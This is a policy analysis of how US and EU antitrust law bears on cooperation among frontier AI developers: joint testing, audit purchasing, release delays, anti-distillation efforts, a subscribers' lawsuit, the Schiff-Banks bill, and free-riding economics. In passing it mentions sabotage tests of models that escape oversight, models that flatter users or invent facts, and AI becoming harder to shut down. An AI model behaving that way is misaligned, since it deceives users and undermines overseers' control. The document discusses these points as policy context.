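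AI developers could make a similar distinction. They can use the same hacking test, as the carmakers could use the same filler neck. But if they also promise not to test more thoroughly than the others, or not to advertise a safer model, they are agreeing to limit competition on safety.

The Commission acted under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU counterpart of section 1. Article 101 applies to American companies with European customers. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, as *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) points out, and private claims can cost even more. The paper nevertheless concludes that carefully structured cooperation on AI safety shouldn't raise serious problems.

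### What the 1984 Act protects

American companies can get some protection from antitrust suits over joint research under a law that Congress passed in 1984. Supporters argued at the time that the threat of such suits was holding back technology. In 1993 Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and in 2004 it extended the law to standards organisations.

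The Act requires courts to judge a covered joint venture under the rule of reason. Covered activities include experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks that jointly designing attacks to test models' safeguards, or exchanging technical benchmarks, would probably qualify. The Act also lets defendants recover legal costs from a plaintiff whose claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

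Companies get these protections automatically, but they can reduce the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They have to name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes a notice. If a rival then proves that the venture cost it $10 million, the members owe about $10 million plus interest and costs, instead of $30 million. The government can still sue, because accepting the notification doesn't mean it approves the venture.

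The biggest gap for AI developers is that the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products. A joint test would probably qualify, but a promise not to release a model that fails it probably wouldn't. The Act also excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices, sales and marketing unless the venture reasonably requires them. It guarantees companies the rule of reason only for making or carrying out a contract, so the informal safety calls that Musk suggested might get no protection.

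A standards organisation qualifies for the lower damages only if it has open and balanced procedures, aims for consensus and allows appeals. An authority in which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held all the votes would struggle to meet these conditions. Even if it did, the lower damages would apply only to the organisation, not to the companies taking part, so the Act wouldn't have reduced the damages Allied Tube owed, for example.

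### Buying audits together

If developers hired evaluators through a purchasing group, they would be competitors acting together as buyers. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to genuine purchasing groups because these can lower costs. But buyers who agree on the most they will pay without combining their purchases may be running a price-fixing cartel, which is illegal per se.

From the 1990s until 2023, American hospitals had a clear safe harbour for joint purchasing. Federal policy was not to challenge an arrangement, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met two conditions. The group's purchases had to make up less than 35% of all sales of the product in its market, so that it would have trouble forcing suppliers to accept unfairly low prices. Joint purchases also had to cost less than 20% of each competing member's revenue, because rivals that have most of their costs in common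 can more easily keep their prices in line with one another.

Frontier developers would easily meet the 20% condition, because evaluations cost very little compared with computing power and staff. They would probably fail the 35% condition. Few other organisations need frontier models tested before release, so a group that included most developers would buy most of these tests. European guidelines set a lower threshold, treating joint buying as unlikely to be a problem if the members' combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

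A group above these thresholds isn't necessarily illegal, but it needs a better defence. The obvious complaint is that the developers could force down evaluators' fees until skilled people left for other work. They could also make the evaluations worse by all demanding the same right to edit reports, since evaluators would have no customer with better terms to turn to. If the developers jointly refused to hire an evaluator that had published a harsh report, that would be a boycott.

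The old hospital policy described safeguards that would reduce these risks. Members could stay free to buy elsewhere, an independent agent could negotiate for the group, and the agent could keep each member's communications secret from the others. These safeguards fit AI audits quite well, since developers don't want rivals to read their correspondence with evaluators.

### Sharing tests and results

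Sharing a test suite carries the least antitrust risk of the arrangements developers have discussed. Each company can run the tests itself, keep its scores private and launch when it likes. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the benefits to competition are easy to explain. The 1984 Act also covers this kind of research if the companies sign a contract.

The main danger is a biased test suite. For example, developers that keep their weights secret could write a test that no company publishing its weights could pass, whatever the actual risk. They may have good reasons for such a test, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. But the steel companies also had reasons to worry about plastic, so good reasons don't rule out bias. Developers can reduce the danger by letting outsiders propose tests, publishing the reasons for each one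 and giving independent experts the deciding votes. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a standard as lawful if anyone can help set it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and every company can use the standard on fair terms.

Exchanging results on unreleased models is harder to defend, but it is probably lawful if the companies strictly limit what they exchange. Suppose OpenAI plans to cut its prices because it expects a strong new model from Anthropic. OpenAI then sees test results showing that the model is worse than expected, and keeps its prices where they are. The companies haven't agreed on prices, but OpenAI's customers pay more than they would have without the exchange. Felstead raises a similar concern about giving competitors access to unreleased models.

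American courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason, and they worry more about these exchanges in markets with few sellers, such as frontier AI. Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by sending results to a neutral body and sharing only what other developers' safety staff need to know. If a tester finds a new jailbreak, for instance, rivals can check their own models for it without learning the tested model's coding scores or launch date. A temporary cybersecurity law from 2015 created an antitrust exemption for sharing details of cyber threats. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in applying that exemption to AI research but recommends an explicit one, because it is unclear how much the existing exemption covers.

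Europe is stricter about such exchanges. The EU's highest court ruled in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a violation, and it presumes that a company that stays in the market uses what it learns. An Anthropic employee who heard OpenAI's launch date on a safety call would do well to object and report it to Anthropic's lawyers at once, because staying silent and promising to forget the date would be a weak defence.

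### Holding back models and shutting out rivals

An agreement not to release a model until it passes a test is much riskier legally, because it restricts output. Felstead analyses several versions proposed by Alaga and Schuett, two AI governance researchers. The risk is small if each developer decides for itself to hold back dangerous models, because they have made no agreement. But if developers sign a contract with each other to stop work when a model fails, a court could well condemn the contract under the per se rule.

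In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. When one company's model fails, the auditor tells the others, and they also stop work on similar models. Felstead thinks that independent, objective tests would give the companies at least an arguable case that the rule of reason applies. But one company's failure would still restrict another company's output. The plan would be easier to defend if each company had to hold back only its own failing model, because any company whose model passed could launch it immediately. Even then, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had agreed to sign matching contracts.

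The companies could cite a 1984 case about college football, in which the Supreme Court declined to use the per se rule because sports teams need some common rules to have a product. The comparison isn't very strong, because developers already sell models without any such agreement, and the Court struck down the colleges' limits on televised games anyway. If AI developers did get the rule of reason, they would still have to deal with the engineers' case. They might argue that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. That is at least a benefit to competition, but it would be hard to justify keeping a popular product off the market on that basis.

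Felstead points out that companies can't trust an agreement to pause without commitments, monitoring and consequences for cheating, which are also good evidence that the agreement exists. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would take a very different view of a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. Such a promise would also do much less to slow the companies down.

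A law that required every developer to pass a test before release would solve most of the antitrust problem, because companies that follow a legal requirement aren't conspiring. Informal government support protects them much less. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up fuel prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. Developers therefore couldn't count on the White House accord to protect a joint decision to delay their models.

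European law leaves more room for such an agreement. It has no exact equivalent of the per se rule, and Article 101 can exempt even a serious restriction. To qualify, the agreement must bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and not eliminate competition. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement under which washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales would stop making or importing their least energy-efficient machines. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as buyers' lower electricity bills.

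The washing-machine agreement is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for AI developers. The European Commission could estimate how much electricity the better machines would save, and the companies still competed on price and quality. AI developers would have to show that delaying a release prevented enough harm to justify the delay, when they may not know how likely the harm is. Their agreement would also have to satisfy American law, so a European exemption wouldn't help a developer sued in California.

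Denying access to a company that fails a test can be lawful or highly risky, depending on what the others deny it. A testing body can refuse its safety mark to a model that fails a fair test, as long as customers remain free to buy the model and decide for themselves how much the mark is worth. Developers would face much greater legal risk if they agreed with cloud companies that nobody would rent computing power to the company that failed.

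This would look a lot like the gas burner case. The gas association brought together burner makers and the utilities that supplied the gas. The Frontier Model Forum includes model developers, and three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are among the largest sellers of cloud computing. A developer that couldn't rent computing power from any of the three might be unable to run its model. If they agreed to cut a developer off, a court could apply the per se rule even after the 1985 decision, because together they would control something the developer needed to compete.

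A smaller group could run into similar trouble by restricting access to a tool. In 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, to find and fix security flaws in important software. Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the group, called Project Glasswing, could amount to an illegal joint refusal to deal with outsiders. For example, Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors couldn't. The argument is strongest if the members helped decide whom to leave out. If Anthropic chose the members by itself, it was probably choosing its customers, which American law usually allows.

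Any shared testing body would similarly need to separate judging a model from punishing its developer. The body could publish the test, the result and the reasons for the result, and let the developer appeal and try again. Cloud companies, customers and governments could then each decide how to respond. Governments could ban the model, which competitors acting together generally can't do.

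## How far antitrust law deters AI developers in practice

Fear of antitrust law has kept AI developers from discussing some kinds of cooperation, but it probably isn't the main reason they don't test each other's models. They have been most cautious about acting together to prevent copying or to slow development, both of which are legally riskier than testing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for an antitrust waiver, OpenAI said it didn't need one, and a group of subscribers sued both companies.

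### Distillation as a test case

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company avoids joint testing because of antitrust law or because it doesn't want a rival examining its model. The law's effect is easier to see in how developers respond to distillation, in which one company copies another's model by training on its outputs. American developers badly want to stop Chinese companies from doing this, so they have little reason to invent excuses for not cooperating to prevent it.

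AI developers would also gain a lot by cooperating. Someone Anthropic bans for copying its model can open new accounts at OpenAI or Google, and each company sees only its own part of the campaign. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* repeats a CNAS list of what the companies could usefully share: signs that an account is fake, the networks it connects from, how it behaves, and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code that is hard to reverse, so two companies could discover that they had received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote.

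In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026). Two months later, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had made the Forum "fairly conservative" about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

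Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that antitrust law deters developers. He was under oath and described conversations that members had or hadn't had, not just a general worry. The caution was also hurting the companies. Meserole said that foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months and now did so after about four to six, and he thought distillation was partly responsible. The companies' request to Congress was fairly modest. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, submitted for the same hearing, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, not for an exemption.

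However, joint action against distillation is legally riskier than joint testing. If three companies agree to ban any customer that one of them bans, a customer banned by mistake could accuse them of a boycott.

Just Security describes a bolder plan, in which developers could delay copying by offering each new model only to trusted customers at first. But a copier needs access to only one good model, so the plan works only if every company with a similar model joins in. Their agreement would restrict output, so a court might apply the per se rule. Joint safety testing gives lawyers much less to object to, because it doesn't require anyone to turn away customers or hold back a product.

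### What company lawyers advise

Employees of leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't cooperate more, according to Just Security. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would probably not allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival labs.

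Legal review can discourage a conversation that the lawyers would have approved. Suppose an OpenAI researcher finds a weakness that probably also affects Claude. To tell Anthropic, the researcher would have to explain the weakness to a lawyer and wait for an answer, and may decide to do other work instead. The lawyer also has good reason to be careful, because approving the conversation carries a small risk of a very expensive lawsuit and nobody is likely to complain if it never takes place. Start-ups have even less time for legal reviews, and they can't use the Frontier Model Forum's channel for sharing such information.

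This evidence is plausible but second-hand. The employees are anonymous, and an employee who hears "no" from the legal department may not know whether the lawyers or the executives made the decision. The Just Security article also comes from the Law Reform Institute, which has a stake in the answer. The institute drafted a legislative proposal on the subject, advised the sponsors of a bill in Congress and supports that bill. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

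The lawyers' job got harder in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The guidelines dated from 2000 and weren't about AI, but they described how the agencies would assess a joint project. Under two "safety zones" in the guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a project whose members together had at most 20% of the market, or a research project if at least three other independent efforts could do similar research.

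The major AI developers together hold far more than 20% of their market, so an industry-wide testing body wouldn't have qualified for the first zone. A project between just OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified for the second, since Google, Meta and xAI could do similar research, so the withdrawal did remove some legal reassurance.

The withdrawal of the guidelines doesn't seem to have reduced cooperation. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement about three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models that summer. If developers had been relying on the guidelines to cooperate, they would more likely have done these things before the withdrawal than after it.

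### Amodei's request and the officials' answer

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down and coordinate on safety. He wrote that the government could help by mediating between the labs. It didn't have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports.

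Sam Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin (statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Chris Lehane, who also saw no need for a waiver, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

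The two companies may have agreed about the law. Amodei wanted to discuss the pace of development, which is close to discussing output, while Altman and Lehane were defending work on safety standards, which courts usually allow. Anthropic also took part in that work without a waiver. The three companies' lawyers probably would not have let the talks go on for weeks if they had thought that discussing standards carried a serious legal risk.

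It is also unclear how much a waiver would have protected anyone, because only Congress can stop customers and states from suing. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm warns against using "exemption", "safe harbor" and "guidance" interchangeably, since each gives a different degree of protection.

Current and former antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that big companies could be protected from competition if they were allowed to cooperate while small ones faced rules too expensive to follow. Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers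 and smaller technology companies shared the worry about competition.

Other officials argued that the companies could already do what they needed to. Stanley Woodward, who is running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said existing law allowed for coordination on safety and that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products.

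Two of these officials serve President Trump and two served Biden, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of how federal enforcers view the issue. A developer's lawyer would still find that evidence incomplete, because none of the four can speak for private plaintiffs and the agencies withdrew the guidelines under Khan and Kanter.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The officials were mostly responding to that request, and someone can oppose it without objecting to joint testing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, similarly thinks that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

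### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

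The plaintiffs in the Sherman Act lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown pact rely on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the other companies accepted. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They object to rivals settling the matter among themselves but, as Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they don't argue that the safety fears are fake.

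The plaintiffs have made the request for a waiver part of their case against the companies. They argue that Amodei wouldn't have asked for one unless he knew the plan was coordination between competitors, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. A court may not accept this argument, since people often ask for legal clarity about things that turn out to be legal. But a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that a company is better off not raising the subject in public.

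To win, the AI subscribers have to prove that the executives reached an agreement, rather than each saying that caution was a good idea. They also have to show that a slowdown harmed them, which could be difficult. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a case in which Michigan's attorney general accused BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and their trade association of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. A federal judge dismissed it, finding most of the harms too indirect and too little legal support for the claim that the companies had reduced innovation and product variety. It helps the AI subscribers that they buy directly from the companies they are suing, but it is hard to put a dollar value on a delayed improvement.

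Lawyers can't ignore even a weak case, because the damages could be enormous. Suppose a class of 10 million subscribers convinced a jury that the slowdown had cost each of them $1 a month for a year. The court would triple the $120 million in damages to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. The companies might also have to hand over internal messages long before a trial.

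No ruling in the case is publicly known. The lawsuit is about slowing down rather than testing, and it can't be the reason developers rarely tested together before September 2026. It also hasn't stopped the companies from working together publicly. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly planning a joint standards authority. They and SpaceX signed the White House accord 11 days after the subscribers sued.

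### The Schiff and Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, before the argument about a waiver began. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, are sponsoring it in the House.

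The bill covers six risks. The first is that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. The next three are that AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, that it disrupts critical infrastructure, and that it becomes much harder for people to oversee or shut down. The fifth is that AI improves itself in a way that makes any of these outcomes more likely. The sixth is that AI is vulnerable to intruders who could cause any of these outcomes or who work for one of the four countries.

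A joint test of whether models can help make a biological weapon would clearly qualify. The bill's permitted purposes include evaluating and testing, and assistance can mean lending software, data or staff. But much of the 2025 exercise wouldn't have qualified. Although Anthropic's sabotage tests were about models that escape oversight, a model that flatters its users or makes up facts doesn't obviously create any of the six risks. Companies could still run tests that don't qualify together under ordinary antitrust law.

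The exemption also requires companies to cooperate in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of what they do serving another purpose. Benefits such as lower costs and comparable scores count in favor of a joint test under ordinary antitrust law, but the more of them a test offers, the harder it becomes to argue that the test was exclusively about security.

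A company that is sued would have to prove that it more likely than not met these conditions, which is a serious weakness if the bill is meant to reassure lawyers. Good faith and purpose are questions of fact, so the company might face months of document requests before a judge could accept the defence. The Schiff and Banks bill is modelled on a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. That law required courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that followed its rules, but the bill has no such requirement. It does, however, use the 2015 law's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws consistent with federal ones, so companies would get some protection that federal agencies can't offer.

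The provision on delays would change the law much more than the one on sharing. Just Security gives an example. A 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but each would fear losing customers to the others if it waited alone. If they agreed to wait, they would be jointly holding back their products, and public safety is a poor defence under antitrust law. In this case antitrust law would allow the tests but limit how long the companies could agree to wait for the results.

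Under the bill, the companies could make such an agreement if they first notified the head of the Antitrust Division in writing, naming the risk and describing the restriction. They wouldn't need approval or have to wait for a reply. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them, but would have to show that they were violating antitrust law and that they either couldn't prove they were acting in good faith and solely to address the risk, or were likely to increase the overall risk.

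Just Security's view that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely seems too optimistic. The notice would be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that a late release resulted from an agreement. The bill also states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it includes no such statement for agreements on delay. Companies that colluded on price would still struggle to prove that security was their only purpose, but a smaller company would have to find out about the agreement before it could force them to prove this.

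The bill is unlikely to pass in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, but it seems not to have survived later negotiations. The defence bill itself was in trouble after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends in early January, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

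They might succeed next time, because Schiff's party will control both chambers and senators are still willing to grant antitrust exemptions. In September, the Senate voted 77 to 22 to give one to college sports. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a narrower proposal, an October bill that would have federal officials write guidance on distillation and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence.

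### What happened in cybersecurity

Supporters of the bill point to cybersecurity, where companies also said that antitrust law stopped them from warning each other. A bank that has been attacked can help other banks by telling them which internet addresses the attackers used and what their malicious software looks like. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share such details with competitors because their lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns.

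Companies really did fear that sharing information about cyber threats would break antitrust law, but they were mostly mistaken. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that it didn't intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange such information. Lawyers were still warning clients about similar exchanges in 2014, so companies can evidently go on fearing antitrust law long after the government has said that it sees no problem.

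The agencies tried again in April 2014, explaining in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law because it is very different from sharing prices, costs or business plans. Later that year, before Congress had passed any exemption, four competing security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, were exchanging malware samples through a new group, the Cyber Threat Alliance. However, something other than the statement may have persuaded them.

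Congress passed the exemption in December 2015, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. According to Just Security, the law may have changed little about what companies could legally do, but it made their legal position far clearer.

The law also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up an automated system for exchanging threat information, which began operating in 2016. Companies and government agencies that join can send in indicators, such as an attacker's internet address, and receive those sent by others. The department's inspector general found in 2020 that many had joined but few were contributing, and that the indicators often came with too little context to be useful. The inspector general reported in 2024 that use of the system had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators participants shared had dropped by more than 90% between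 2020 and 2022.

The inspector general said the decline happened because an important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns and the officials in charge had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Neither cause involved antitrust, and removing a legal obstacle hadn't given anyone a reason to do the work of contributing.

This is only a partial test of the antitrust exemption, because companies in this system share through the government. The exemption matters more when companies share directly with each other, as members of the Cyber Threat Alliance do. Much of that sharing is private, and there are no good public figures on whether it grew after 2015. The law's protection has also been less dependable than it looked, since Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for a short time.

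AI developers would probably find it harder to share test results than banks do to share threat indicators, because an indicator such as an attacker's internet address reveals almost nothing about the bank that reports it. Mondaq's article notes that the 2014 statement fits sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities in AI models but doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities, the pace of development or release dates. An antitrust exemption would let companies share test results, but they could still withhold them from rivals.

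### Guidance that companies could ask for now

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*. The Chamber had asked a panel of unnamed antitrust specialists with a wide range of political views whether rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a new law exempting such agreements but thought that guidance from the agencies would help.

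Panel members gave different reasons for seeing no need for an exemption. One wanted the government to regulate AI directly. Another accepted that fear of lawsuits might discourage useful cooperation, but thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. A third pointed to the long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. A fourth cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the engineers' society and objected to any approach that weighed safety against competition, because people would soon demand the same treatment for other social goals. The panel was considering a coordinated slowdown, which is harder to justify under antitrust law than joint testing. If most members saw no need for an exemption even for a slowdown, they would be unlikely to think joint testing needs one.

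The agencies have been slow to provide guidance. They were still revising the withdrawn guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement is known to have appeared since. In September, Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. But Woodward is only filling in at the Antitrust Division. As of late November, the Senate hadn't yet voted on Adam Candeub, President Trump's nominee for permanent head.

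A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue over it. The department's answer, called a business review letter, doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the company has to accept that its plan will become public. The process also often takes months, according to Just Security. That is far too slow for a researcher who has just found a dangerous jailbreak, but less of a problem for a yearly round of cross-testing or a new standards body. OpenAI and Anthropic had time for their lawyers to work on a testing contract in 2026, but no developer is publicly known to have requested a letter about joint testing. If antitrust law were the main obstacle to joint testing, at least one developer would probably have requested one.

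## Free riding and the sharing of costs

Even if lawyers approved a shared test, each developer would do best if the others paid for it. A developer can also free ride by using tests that others publish, or by selling its model while others hold theirs back. Chipmakers and chemical companies have faced similar problems, and chemical companies now share many costs because the law requires it.

### When everyone wants a test and nobody pays

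Suppose n developers could all use the same test, which costs c to build and run and is worth b to each of them. Together they gain nb, so the test is worth funding jointly if nb exceeds c. But a developer that funds it alone pays c and gains only b, so it will do this only if b exceeds c. When c lies between b and nb, the test is worth funding jointly, but no developer will fund it alone.

Take five developers, a benefit of 4 each and a cost of 10, all in millions of dollars. The test is worth 20 to the group, twice what it costs. If all five pay, each contributes 2 and comes out 2 ahead. But the test can go ahead without all five:

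| Companies paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | none ride free |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 10.00 | −6.00 | 4.00 |

Each payer gains 0.67 if three companies pay, but would lose 1 if only two did. So three companies pay, two ride free, and none has a reason to switch. If one payer dropped out, the other two would cancel the test and the dropout would lose its 0.67. If a free rider started paying, its gain would fall from 4 to 1.50. In general, the smallest number of companies that will pay is the first whole number above c divided by b. Here c divided by b is 2.5, so that number is three.

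It is hard to settle which three of the five companies will pay, because a free rider gains six times as much as a payer and each company would rather wait for others to volunteer. If all five wait, there is no test, and no company can change that alone. Suppose they can't agree on who should pay, so each signs up with the same probability, and the test goes ahead if at least three do. That probability settles at about 27%, where signing up and staying out have the same average payoff. The test then happens only about 13% of the time.

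The companies could agree to run the test only if all five pay. Each would then gain 2 by paying and nothing by refusing, so each should pay. But the threat to cancel isn't very believable, because if one company refused, the other four could still gain 1.50 each by going ahead without it.

Repetition helps more, because developers release new models every few months and would need many tests. A company that refuses to pay its share of 2 saves that amount once. If the others respond by giving up on joint testing, it loses a gain of 2 on every later test, so it should pay if it expects more than one later test.

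The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups find it easier than large ones to provide things that benefit every member. He also pointed out that a member who benefits enough may pay the whole cost. In the example, a developer that valued the test at 12 would buy it alone, and the other four would use it for free. Something like this may already happen when Anthropic builds tests for its own models and then publishes them.

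### Money, results and restraint

Financial free riding is the easiest kind to prevent, because a common testing body can refuse to test a model until its maker pays. The body might still choose to charge some members less than their tests cost. Felstead lists shared computing power among the ways developers could cooperate, partly because it would support smaller labs. A small lab that used more than it paid for would not be free riding, because the others would have agreed to subsidize it.

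Safety work is harder to charge for once it is published. If Anthropic spends months writing biology questions that test for dangerous answers and then releases them, OpenAI can use them the same day without paying. OpenAI saves the cost of designing the test but still has to run it, because Claude's results don't show whether GPT models give dangerous answers.

A group can share its results only with members, as the Frontier Model Forum does with some of its exchanges. But members can also free ride by reading every report and submitting few of their own. Many of the companies that joined the US government's cyber threat exchange seem to have done this. Free riding by members is hard to detect because a company that reports no problems may have found none, may not have looked, or may be withholding what it found.

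A company free rides on another's restraint when it goes ahead with a release while the other delays to finish testing. In a 2019 paper cited by Felstead, Amanda Askell and colleagues call this race to the bottom a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it will do better by defecting.

If a company doesn't help pay for a shared test, the others still have a useful test, but if it ships while they wait, it can take their customers and create the danger they were waiting to avoid. Suppose that five developers would each gain a safety benefit worth 4 if they all waited a month, and that waiting costs each of them 2 in delayed sales, leaving each 2 ahead. A company that ships while the others wait might win customers worth 5. If one dangerous model is enough to cause the harm, nobody gets the safety benefit, but the company that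 shipped early still gains 5 instead of the 2 it would have gained if all five had waited. The four that waited each lose 2 in delayed sales and another 1.25 in customers.

Three willing companies were enough to fund the test in the first example. Here four willing companies achieve nothing.

### Which kind matters most for AI

Running a standard test can be cheap. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton, ran nine models through more than 21,000 trials on nine sets of tasks for about $40,000. Most of the tasks tested ordinary skills such as coding and using websites. Good tests of dangerous abilities cost more to design because they need experts. METR had skilled people work for more than 1,500 hours on one collection of software tasks to find out how long the tasks take a human.

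Evaluators' budgets are also small by the industry's standards. METR received $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, in 2024. Congress provided up to $10 million that year for the American institute that became CAISI, and Britain gave the predecessor of its own institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with just over $10 million from four developers and several philanthropic donors. These figures are old, and testing has become more expensive as AI agents work for longer.

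Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs $10 million and five developers split the cost equally, paying $2 million each. A developer with sales of $50 billion a year sells about $4.1 billion worth in 30 days. If the developer loses 2% of those sales by releasing a model 30 days late, that is about $82 million, or 41 times its share of the test. The 2% is a guess, but even a loss of 0.25% would match the cost of the whole test.

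Proposed review periods are long enough for the cost of delay to matter. Hassabis suggested 30 days for the standards body, and the 2026 executive order calls for the same. Just Security cites earlier reports that the government had considered 90 days. A delay of that length would cost the developer in the example nearly $250 million.

A delay can also use up much of a company's lead. Just Security reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability in mid-2026. A 90-day delay would take up about two fifths to three quarters of that lead. The real loss may be smaller, because a rival that copies a model by distillation can't start until it has access to the model. But a delay doesn't slow a rival that trains a strong model independently.

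Of the three kinds of free riding, free riding on other developers' restraint is probably the largest problem by a wide margin. Free riding on test results comes next, because good tests take scarce experts months to write and anyone can use a published one for free. Free riding on money comes last, since the Safety Fund shows that several developers can pay into a shared fund when the sums are small and nobody has to delay a product.

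### Joint registration in Europe

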